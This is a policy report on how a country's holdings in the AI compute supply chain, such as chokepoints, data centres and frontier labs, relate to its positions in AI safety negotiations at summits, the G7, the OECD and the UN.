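# How a country's place in the compute supply chain shapes its stance in AI safety negotiations

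## The supply chain, the negotiations and the question

Governments negotiate over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) at a series of AI summits and in the G7, the OECD and the United Nations. They have very unequal shares of the chips, factories and companies on which advanced AI depends. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States cast one of the two votes against. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to an estimate based on customs records in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

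The United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the body. The United States has the most to lose from outside rules, and may have voted no because the body might one day lead to them. But Paraguay has neither an advanced chip industry nor a company that trains leading AI models. A government may also vote no because it thinks the dangers of AI are small, or because it wants the UN to stay out of the matter, which is the reason the American representative gave. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how AI hardware is made and what a vote or a signature commits a government to.

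### From chip design to AI model

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. The compute supply chain begins with companies such as Nvidia, Google and Huawei, which design processors that do many calculations in parallel. Other companies supply the chip factories with machines, refined silicon, gallium and other inputs. In fabrication, a factory prints the design onto silicon to make the logic die, the part of the chip that calculates. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the die fast enough to keep it running, and a packaging plant joins the two into one part. Data-centre operators install thousands of these chips and supply them with power and cooling, and cloud companies rent out their use. The chain ends with frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train AI models at or near the highest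 current level of capability.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so cloud and lab count as separate steps. But some companies occupy several steps. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own models.

A single AI chip crosses several borders during production. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* traces an Nvidia processor from its American designers to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC prints the finest features with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It then adds memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain because American rules restrict the company's access to TSMC.

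Some steps have many suppliers and others have one or two. A chokepoint is a step controlled by so few suppliers that one of them can halt the rest of the chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent. A lone supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, shown in the last column below. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

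| Step | Market | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials | Gallium production, by country | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and materials | Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Memory and packaging | High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Memory and packaging | Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Data centres and cloud | Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
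| Frontier labs | Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The supply chain is highly concentrated near the machines and materials and modestly concentrated near the finished models. Akimitsu adds that a critical input usually makes up so small a share of the final cost that a price rise hardly matters, whereas losing the input stops production. The holder of a chokepoint therefore has influence mainly because it can withhold the input. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, also observes that such control may give a state power that does not derive directly from military superiority.

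The scores need careful reading when applied to states. Akimitsu counts countries for gallium, while the index counts companies for cloud platforms. If most of the companies at a step answer to the same government, that government has leverage that the score doesn't measure, even if a competition authority would consider seven or so equal competitors a healthy market. Cloud is an example. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025.

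A chokepoint differs from a shortage. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the leading type of advanced packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Memory and packaging, rather than fabrication, limited output that year. These shortages can ease as factories expand, but TSMC would keep its hold on fabrication even if dies were plentiful, because no other company can do the work.

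Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission to sell certain goods abroad. The United States has restricted China's purchases of chip-making equipment and, since October 2022, of advanced AI chips broadly. It has since tightened and loosened these controls several times. Some of its allies also restrict equipment such as ASML's machines.

### Where governments negotiate

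The AI summits, the G7, the OECD and the UN differ more in who may attend than in what they can oblige anyone to do. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the commitments states make in such forums as soft law, meaning promises without legal force. Companies and civil-society groups attend many of the meetings, but in Natorski's account governments still decide the agenda, the text and what happens afterwards. Only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant of these efforts.

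The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The host government chooses whom to invite, and each guest then decides whether to sign the closing declaration. Fortune (2026) called the New Delhi declaration nonbinding, and the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) confirms this. Its signatories "take note of" a charter on access to AI, which they describe as a "voluntary and non-binding framework", and they do much the same for several other voluntary initiatives. Ninety states, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. A government that signs such a text risks little except that critics will quote it later. Refusing can be riskier, since a missing name stands out on a long list.

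The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, as it did in the foreign ministers' joint declaration (G7, 2026). In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the group launched the Hiroshima process, its work on guiding principles, a code of conduct and, later, voluntary reporting for developers of advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains "voluntary guidance" for the organisations that build the most advanced systems. A government that backs the code is therefore making a request that companies can decline, and it commits itself to little. Because the seven members work by consensus, a published text reflects what all of them could accept but doesn't show who resisted which parts.

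Other states can take part in the Hiroshima process through its Friends Group, which began in May 2024 as a voluntary framework for governments that support the spirit of the process, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), and its action plan for the year was also voluntary. Joining is even less of a burden for a member with no frontier lab at home, because it has no developer to which the code would apply.

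The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, can adopt Decisions that bind every member except those that abstain, but it has chosen not to do so for AI. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), revised in 2023 and 2024, has no legal force, but it expresses a political commitment, and governments are expected to do their best to put it into practice. States outside the OECD may adhere to it too. Governments face somewhat more scrutiny than at a summit, because an OECD committee must report regularly on how they are carrying out the Recommendation. Some of the text also bears directly on safety. Since the 2024 revision, it has called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm.

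Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Kenya's vote counts as much as that of the United States. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not legally binding on governments, but its decisions about the UN's own bodies do take effect. After the February vote, 40 experts began a three-year term, during which they must produce an annual scientific report. The Assembly decides much of its business without a vote, which leaves little record of individual positions. When a member requests a recorded vote, as the United States did in February, the record shows how each participating state voted, and a state in a small minority faces some isolation.

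The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 members did not vote, and their silence is harder to interpret. Some may have wished to avoid the question, and others may have had nobody in the room. A member two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote, so an absence need not reflect any view about AI.

Governments can also join the US-led supply-chain partnership Pax Silica, which dates from December 2025, or the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding members signed its agreement in July 2026.

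### What the question asks

If an observer knows a state's material stake in a proposed rule and its stated beliefs about AI risk before a negotiation begins, which better predicts the position the state will take?

A state's holdings are what it has in the supply chain, counted by location, ownership or chokepoint. A data centre in Indonesia that belongs to an American company is Indonesian by location and American by ownership. A state's material stake in an AI rule is what it would gain or lose in money, security or leverage because of what it holds or lacks. The stake therefore depends on both the rule and the country. A duty to test new models before release would fall mainly on states with frontier labs. A scheme to share computing power with poorer countries would draw on whoever has data centres and benefit those who have none, so a state with no holdings can still have a large stake.

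Stated risk belief means what a government says officially about how likely and how grave the harms of advanced AI are. Officials may privately think otherwise, and a government may have reasons to sound more or less alarmed than it is, but official statements are what outsiders can collect and compare. A position, or stance, is what a government does in a negotiation, whether it signs, votes, proposes, objects or stays away. An export control is not a position in this sense, because a government imposes it under its own law, but it does show how that government uses its holdings.

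Predicting a country's position is a more modest aim than explaining what caused it. If close allies of the United States could buy advanced chips more easily and also tended to vote with Washington, chip holdings would predict votes quite well, even though the alliance produced both. A cause can also be useless for prediction. If every government were equally worried about AI, that worry might be why they all joined the negotiations, but it would not help predict which of them will object to a particular clause. A country's stake and its stated beliefs may also be linked, since a government with a large AI industry has a motive to describe the risks as manageable. Its stated beliefs would then predict its position partly because they reflect its stake in the industry.

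This report compares sixteen governments: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, France, India, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Canada, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Kenya. Together they cover every step of the chain, from Dutch lithography and Korean memory to American frontier labs. They also include states with almost no part in it, because a comparison limited to countries with large holdings could not show whether a country without them would have behaved differently. The sixteen were chosen deliberately rather than at random, and they include most of the states that control a chokepoint but only a handful of the far more numerous states that do not. A pattern among them may therefore not hold for the whole UN membership.

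The sixteen governments also yield fewer than sixteen independent observations, because some of them speak jointly. After the February vote, the representative of Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and several other states, in a speech that covered France, the Netherlands, Canada and South Korea. Taiwan has perhaps the most important chokepoint of all, the company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, but there are hardly any Taiwanese positions to predict. It has no seat at the UN, belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and is the only one of the sixteen missing from the list of those that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

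## What each explanation predicts

A government can have several material interests that favor different positions. South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which gives it some leverage over American chip designers. It also buys finished processors from those designers, and it has AI companies that a safety rule might burden. An analyst could therefore find a material reason for almost any vote South Korea cast. A fair test needs separate versions of the material explanation, each of which evidence could contradict.

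### Costs, leverage, dependence and access

The cost version predicts that a state will resist rules whose costs fall on its own firms. It comes from research on environmental treaties. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) uses two quantities to explain why only some governments support strict pollution limits. Ecological vulnerability is the damage pollution does to a country. Abatement cost is what the government's position would oblige the country to spend, as a share of national income. A country with high vulnerability and low costs is a "pusher" that demands strict rules, and one with low vulnerability and high costs is a "dragger". Countries that score high on both ("intermediates") or low on both ("bystanders") fall in between.

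The theory has a mixed record. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) reports that the theory largely predicted countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer, but on acid rain it explained only the pushers' positions. The paper also describes a test by Rowlands, who used the theory to predict whether 24 countries would promote a climate agreement, resist it or stay passive. Eleven behaved as predicted. Random guessing among the three categories would get eight right on average, and would get at least eleven right about one time in seven.

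The theory needs two changes before it can apply to AI. First, it has to count costs net of any gain. On ozone and acid rain, countries with pollution-control technology to sell favoured stricter rules. A country whose labs already run expensive safety tests might likewise profit from a rule that forced foreign competitors to run them too. Second, the cost explanation has to keep only the abatement-cost half of the original theory and leave the vulnerability half to the belief explanation. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta could use skin cancer rates and measurements of acid deposition, but nobody has a comparable figure for a country's exposure to advanced AI. The gravest harms would presumably reach every country, and governments differ instead in how likely they think those harms are.

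The leverage version predicts that a state that controls a chokepoint will want rules that preserve its hold over others. It rests on the idea that power settles the terms of international agreements. *Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner 1991) compares several kinds of communication. In radio broadcasting and satellite observation, where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, no common rules emerged and powerful states acted as they wished. Where power was more even and states needed to coordinate, as they did over radio frequencies, they agreed on rules, and bargaining power largely decided whose preferred rules were adopted. Krasner describes these coordination disputes as a choice among points on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no state can gain more unless another gets less. Every state preferred some deal to none, but they wanted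 different ones.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a supply network gives a state that kind of power. Networks of finance, information and production tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). The government also needs suitable laws and agencies at home. The United States could use the internet for surveillance but could not readily expel other countries from it, because it had no institutions for forcing its internet companies to cut them off. By the same reasoning, ASML's monopoly gives the Dutch government leverage only because Dutch law lets it refuse an export licence.

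Farrell and Newman do not predict how states will behave in treaty talks, so the prediction here is an inference from their theory. A chokepoint holder should oppose any rule that guarantees supply to everyone or lets an international body decide who gets it. It should welcome a rule that uses its own exports for enforcement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a rule, under which only countries that meet the safeguards of an international AI agency could import state-of-the-art chips. The cost version predicts American resistance to such a treaty because it would burden American labs, while the leverage version predicts at least some American interest because American chips would be the reward for compliance.

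Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, had an even broader idea of power. She described "structural power" as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*), which comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Ereli (2026) argues in *The Compute Hierarchy* that all four increasingly depend on compute. A state with this much power may not need to threaten anyone, or even attend negotiations. That makes Strange's idea hard to test on diplomatic records, because silence, refusal and enthusiasm could all be signs of strength. The leverage version avoids this problem because it applies only to clauses that would change who controls supply.

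The dependence version predicts that a buyer will follow its supplier. It rests on an idea older than Farrell and Newman's, that a country with no substitute for an import is open to pressure from the seller. Ereli cites the American deals with Gulf governments in May 2025, which combined chip allocations with security guarantees, investment and political alignment. But Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with each great power on only some issues, and act as go-betweens. Dependence can even drive a state away from its supplier. Farrell and Newman note that Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after Washington cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers. The prediction is therefore clearest in the short term, before a buyer has had time to find or build an alternative.

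The access version predicts that a state with little compute will ask for access to it and for capacity-building, meaning help with training, money and infrastructure. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta observe that payments from richer countries can change a poorer country's position on an environmental treaty, and that a reluctant state may sign mainly to get such resources. Ereli reports a proposal to treat compute as a development issue, with a fund modelled on Gavi, the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries. But asking for help has no downside, so most governments without data centres would probably do it whatever they thought about safety. A better test is whether such a government withholds support from a safety text that offers no access or, when offered chips in return, accepts a limit it had opposed.

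### Belief in the danger

In the belief explanation, officials do not at first know what their country's interests are. Haas (1992) argues that this is common when a problem is technical and its consequences are uncertain. Officials then turn to what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. The experts explain what causes the problem and how each policy would affect it. Officials may conclude that their country has an interest they had not recognised. If the experts gain posts in ministries and international bodies, their view can outlast the original alarm.

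West Germany, for example, changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. The damage had begun earlier, so the policy changed because Germans learned of it.

Haas's argument implies, though Haas does not say so explicitly, that a government that considers advanced AI gravely dangerous will accept burdensome limits whatever it holds in the supply chain, while one that considers the danger slight will refuse them even if the burden would fall on others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to AI, assuming that governments with a stronger belief in large-scale risk will worry less about sovereignty. Finke's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted international inspections because they feared nuclear war. This precedent is weaker than it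 looks, because the treaty makes inspections compulsory only for members without nuclear weapons. The states with the largest arsenals therefore gave up the least, much as the leverage version would predict.

Krasner and Haas disagree about how much knowledge matters. Krasner found that information and knowledge counted for less than relative power in communications. Haas concedes that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and that it is unclear how well expert consensus predicts behaviour, since states have often responded differently to the same evidence. Later research has done little to settle this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of it consisted of single case studies, usually about scientists. A case chosen because experts succeeded is little help in estimating how often they fail.

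The prediction is also incomplete, because a government can think a danger is serious without thinking that a particular limit would reduce it. Haas mentions talks on international commodity agreements that collapsed after new knowledge persuaded the parties that cooperation would bring no joint gains. A government might similarly fear loss of control over AI and conclude that its own labs should move faster, so that they solve the problem before less careful competitors do. A fair test has to consider what a government says about the remedy as well as the danger.

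### Alliance, party and host

Several influences that neither explanation covers could predict countries' positions on their own. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta summarise Kawashima's interview study of climate policy in five industrialised countries, which found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost. Pressure from within the European Union had influenced Britain, and Japan had wanted an active international role. All these influences have close equivalents in AI diplomacy.

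| Rival explanation | Prediction | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with Washington or Beijing | The state takes its ally's side | An ally that could do without its partner's chips still votes with it |
| Party in power | The position changes when the government does | The position reverses while holdings and official risk assessments stay the same |
| Wish for status as a host | The host backs a text that many states will sign | The state returns to its earlier demands once another country is host |

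Alliance is the hardest explanation to separate from dependence, because many of Washington's allies also buy American chips. The United Arab Emirates helps distinguish the two, since it relies on those chips but has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States. Hosting affects at least four of the sixteen governments, as Britain, South Korea, France and India have each held a summit. A host gains prestige from a long list of signatures, so it has a reason to remove clauses that might put off an important guest, even clauses it would otherwise want.

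### Where the two main explanations disagree

Suppose that a limit on AI would cost a country *C*. Its government believes that the limit would reduce the probability of a disaster by *r*, and that the disaster would cost the country *L*. If it simply weighs the expected benefit against the cost, it accepts the limit when

*r* × *L* > *C*.

Under the cost explanation, countries' positions differ mainly because *C* differs, whereas under the belief explanation they differ because governments have different views of *r* and *L*. Both predict refusal when the cost is high and the government thinks the danger is slight, so such refusals can't show which explanation is right, however many there are. Cases where the two explanations predict opposite positions are more informative. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme, these are the intermediates and the bystanders, the two groups for which their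 theory's predictions are least definite.

The table applies the same reasoning to all four versions of the material explanation. "Grave" and "slight" refer to what the government officially says about the danger.

| Version | State and proposal | Stated danger | Material prediction | Belief prediction | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Has a frontier lab; binding tests before release | Grave | Resists | Accepts | Yes |
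| Cost | Has a frontier lab; binding tests before release | Slight | Resists | Resists | No |
| Cost | Has no lab; binding tests before release | Grave | Has no reason to object | Accepts | No |
| Cost | Has no lab; binding tests before release | Slight | Has no reason to object | Resists | Yes, weakly |
| Leverage | Controls a chokepoint; a safety body would decide who is supplied | Grave | Resists | Accepts | Yes |
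| Leverage | Controls a chokepoint; its own exports would enforce a costly limit | Slight | Supports | Resists | Yes |
| Dependence | Relies on a supplier that opposes a limit | Grave | Opposes or abstains | Accepts | Yes |
| Dependence | Relies on a supplier that backs a costly limit | Slight | Supports | Resists | Yes |
| Access | Has little compute; a limit with no offer of access | Grave | Withholds support | Accepts | Yes |

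The predictions conflict only weakly for a state that has no lab and thinks the danger is small, because having no lab removes a reason to object but doesn't give the state a reason to agree. Paraguay's vote against the UN scientific panel resembles this case, though a wish to side with the United States could also explain it.

A single state can also appear in several rows. The United States has frontier labs and controls chokepoints, so the cost and leverage versions may give opposite predictions for the same proposal. An analyst who chooses whichever version fits after the vote will always find the material explanation correct. The analyst has to choose the version before the vote, based on the proposal's text and who would pay for it.

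### A frontier-lab state that fears loss of control

The first row is the most informative. It covers a state that has a frontier lab and a government that calls loss of control a grave danger. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Suppose this government considers three proposals in turn: a declaration that names the danger, mandatory outside tests that could block a model's release, and a cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model.

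Both explanations predict that the government will sign the declaration, because signing costs almost nothing. They differ on the tests, which would delay products and might stop some altogether. The cost explanation predicts that the government will try to make the tests voluntary, while the belief explanation predicts that it will accept them. A government that keeps the alarming language in the preamble but tries to delete the binding clause is behaving as the cost explanation predicts.

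Whether a government accepts the ceiling can depend on which other states join, even if its belief in the danger stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ceiling would cost the country $50 billion and the government values the losses from a disaster at $10 trillion. The ceiling is then worth accepting if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. If every state with a frontier lab joined, the government might expect a reduction of 1 percentage point, worth $100 billion, and accept. If a rival stayed out and kept training larger models, the expected reduction might shrink to 0.2 percentage points, worth $20 billion, and the government would refuse.

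So a refusal counts against the belief explanation only if the limit would also have bound the country's main competitors. The leading country also worries that a ceiling would help others catch up. Finke puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A government could also announce support for a ceiling so high that its own labs would not reach it for years. That commitment would require little of it, so it is the same kind of evidence as the declaration.

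If the government accepted a ceiling that constrained its labs, the cost version would have failed in this case. But if the government also controlled the supply of chips, it might have another material motive for accepting, because a treaty like Belfield's would increase its influence over everyone else. A state with a frontier lab but no control over the chip supply would be a clearer test.

### Divided governments and convenient beliefs

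Both explanations treat a state as one actor with one set of interests and one opinion, but governments often have several of each. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta record that Britain's Department of the Environment was willing to sign the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions, but that Prime Minister Thatcher overruled it. A prediction based on the department's view would have been wrong. In AI diplomacy, a science ministry may lead at a summit and a foreign ministry at the UN, so the same state may take different positions for reasons unrelated to its holdings or its view of the risk.

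Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that a simple theory gives a first estimate, and that anyone who adds factors must show that they explain substantially more. That is reasonable, especially with only sixteen governments, since a theory with enough factors could fit all of them and predict nothing. Each government also casts a single vote, even after a long quarrel. But the Thatcher episode shows that it matters who states a belief. A statement from someone with the authority to settle the country's position should predict its vote better than a technical agency's report, and we should expect more errors when ministries are known to disagree.

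The more serious objection is that a government's stakes may produce its beliefs. A government with a large AI industry has a motive to play down the risks, while one with no lab can call them grave without losing anything, perhaps in the hope of slowing richer competitors. Haas acknowledges a related difficulty, that leaders may listen only to experts whose advice suits aims they already have.

A government's beliefs about AI can also shape its stake in it. Haas argues that a government may not know its interests until experts have explained the problem. A government that came to fear advanced AI might restrict its own labs, and its stake would then be small because of that fear.

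If the objection were right and stakes fully determined beliefs, governments with similar stakes would say similar things about risk, and no state with a frontier lab would call the danger grave. The table rows that depend on such combinations would be empty. The more governments those rows contain, the less their beliefs can depend on their stakes, at least as outsiders measure those stakes. Timing is also evidence, because a belief put on record before a government had an AI industry to protect cannot be an excuse made up for that industry. A warning that disappears soon after a large investment deserves suspicion.

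Neither check covers influence from abroad. Strange counted control over knowledge and beliefs among the sources of structural power, and much of governments' evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Another country's stake might therefore strongly influence what a government with no lab of its own sincerely believes about the danger.

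## Measuring what a country holds

A country can rank near the top of the compute supply chain by one measure and near the bottom by another. In October 2023 Taiwan had a single cloud region that rented out AI chips, which offered only a processor that Nvidia had launched in 2017. That put Taiwan level with Peru and Argentina, although Taiwanese factories made nearly all the world's leading AI chips.

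An analyst can count the compute on a country's territory, the compute its companies own anywhere in the world, or the chokepoints they control. Counts by location and by headquarters can differ widely. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records both where each activity takes place and where the company behind it has its headquarters. Switzerland holds nine positions by headquarters but only one by production, while Vietnam holds one by headquarters and four by production.

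Each version of the material explanation needs a different measure. The leverage version depends on which chokepoints a country controls, and the access version depends on how much compute is within its borders. The dependence version also requires knowing who owns the machines the country relies on. The cost version depends mainly on whether the country has a frontier lab, so it needs a yes or no rather than a share.

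### Compute on a country's territory

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map where the big cloud companies keep their AI chips. They covered Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Each company groups its data centres into regions, and customers choose the region where their work will run. In October 2023 the researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every region and note which of five Nvidia processors it offered. The main three were the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). The other two were versions for the Chinese market, which no region offered.

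The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the five processors. China had 27 of these regions, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. Eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, one of the best chips, but none in China did, because American export controls had covered it from its launch.

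Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip available in each. They considered the A100 and H100 suited to training advanced models and the V100 suited mainly to running trained ones.

| Category | AI chips on offer, October 2023 | Countries | Members of the comparison set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two largest hosts | A100, and in the United States also H100 | 2 | United States, China |
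| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 15 | South Korea, Japan, Netherlands, United Kingdom, France, India, Singapore, Canada |
| Compute South | V100 only | 13 | Taiwan, Brazil, Indonesia |
| Compute Desert | None from the six companies | All others | United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Kenya |

"Compute North vs. Compute South" argues that a government in the Compute North could require an audit before anyone trains a model in a local data centre. A government in the Compute South could at most decide which finished models run locally, and one in the Compute Desert would have to rely on machines under foreign law. The Compute North may have less power than this suggests, because experts consulted for the paper said developers can usually send training work to American regions without losing much performance. A company that disliked a French audit could therefore train its model in Texas. Distance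 matters more when running a model, since a voice assistant, for example, responds slowly if the server is far away.

The census ranks countries more reliably by the quality of their chips than by the quantity. It counts a region with a few hundred processors the same as one with tens of thousands, which is how China ranked ahead of the United States. Cloud companies keep their chip counts secret. None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would give any numbers, though they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. The census also left out Google's own processors and the private clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves.

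The same group later repeated the exercise with nine companies, adding three European ones. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) estimate in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that the nine cover about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The United States now led with 26 regions to China's 22. Even with more companies included, the number of host countries had risen by only three. We would expect a larger increase if the concentration of 2023 had merely reflected the time new chips take to spread from Nvidia's home market.

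Estimates of how much compute each country holds come from lists of AI supercomputers, the large clusters of chips on which companies train and run models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) puts about 75% of the total performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The UN scientific panel on AI gives the same shares for the 500 largest AI supercomputers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives almost three-quarters for the United States, 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union.

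These estimates agree, but they probably all come from the same data, so an analyst should count them as one. The Carnegie study appeared in June 2026, but its estimate for the United States describes May 2025, the same month as Epoch AI's figures from its list of clusters. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) say in *GPU Clusters* that the data covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, although they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They also withhold the names of Chinese systems and round their specifications. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

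A better check is the estimate from customs records, which does not require anyone to find the data centres. It puts the United States' share at 72%, close to the figure from the clusters, and China's at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. However, customs records are unreliable for smuggled goods. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

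The other fourteen governments have small shares, and the data on them are poor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster known to be operating in South Korea, which the census had placed in the Compute North. Both findings can be right, since a cloud region may have only a modest number of good chips. They also estimate that all the large AI data centres reported in Europe have less computing power combined than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

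Broader measures of computing make Europe look much stronger. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* puts 60% of the world's installed servers in Europe and North America, and the EU had 21% of the machines on a 2023 list of the 500 fastest scientific supercomputers. Most of those machines were not designed for training AI models. Counting them as AI holdings would greatly overstate what France or the Netherlands has at stake.

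### Compute that a country's companies own

All six companies in the 2023 census were American or Chinese, so every AI region it counted in Japan, India or Brazil belonged to a foreign company. Counting regions by owner instead of location therefore changes the totals for almost every country except the United States and China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from estimates of how many AI chips each designer has sold, then divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. The five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. These figures compare chips by their maximum rated speed, which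 may overstate the performance of some designs.

A second study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (2025), uses their October 2023 data to count availability zones, each of which is roughly one to three large data centres. China had 137 zones on its mainland, nearly twice the 73 in the United States. In 37 other countries and territories, American companies owned 219 zones, more than twice the 97 owned by Chinese companies. The count includes zones without AI chips, so it measures influence over cloud computing in general.

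*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total value, and 56% of the value of projects described as serving AI. Host-country companies operated only 11% of the total value, though their share may well be higher because projects worth another 36% had no identified operator. The researchers had to use investment as a stand-in for computing power, and their data stop in 2024.

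Richardson and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including the 2023 census and the Tony Blair Institute's comparison, for equating a data centre's location with national control. Lehdonvirta and colleagues had themselves named the owner's nationality as a gap in their work. The host country and the owner's home state can both have a legal claim, because the host has authority over what happens on its territory and the home state has authority over its companies abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets US law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

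Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a country can tax a foreign-owned data centre on its soil, inspect it and require it to keep certain data in the country. But a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would not give Kenya control over the models trained there, and the data centre would still need foreign chips and regular updates. A foreign-owned data centre should therefore raise the host's score for location but not for ownership. Under the dependence version, it may also be a reason to expect the host to follow the owner's government.

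The choice of owner also reflects politics. Lehdonvirta and colleagues modelled the odds that a cloud zone in a third country belonged to an American company rather than a Chinese one. The odds were about 46% higher for each standard deviation that a country's imports shifted towards the United States, and 35% higher for an equal shift in security ties. They were a third lower for an equal shift in past military disputes from China towards the United States. The sample was small, and the results lost statistical significance once the model allowed for other differences between countries. Even so, they suggest that dependence on American clouds will be as hard to separate from alliance as dependence on American chips.

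### Compute that the counts miss

The figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At the median, smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's total.

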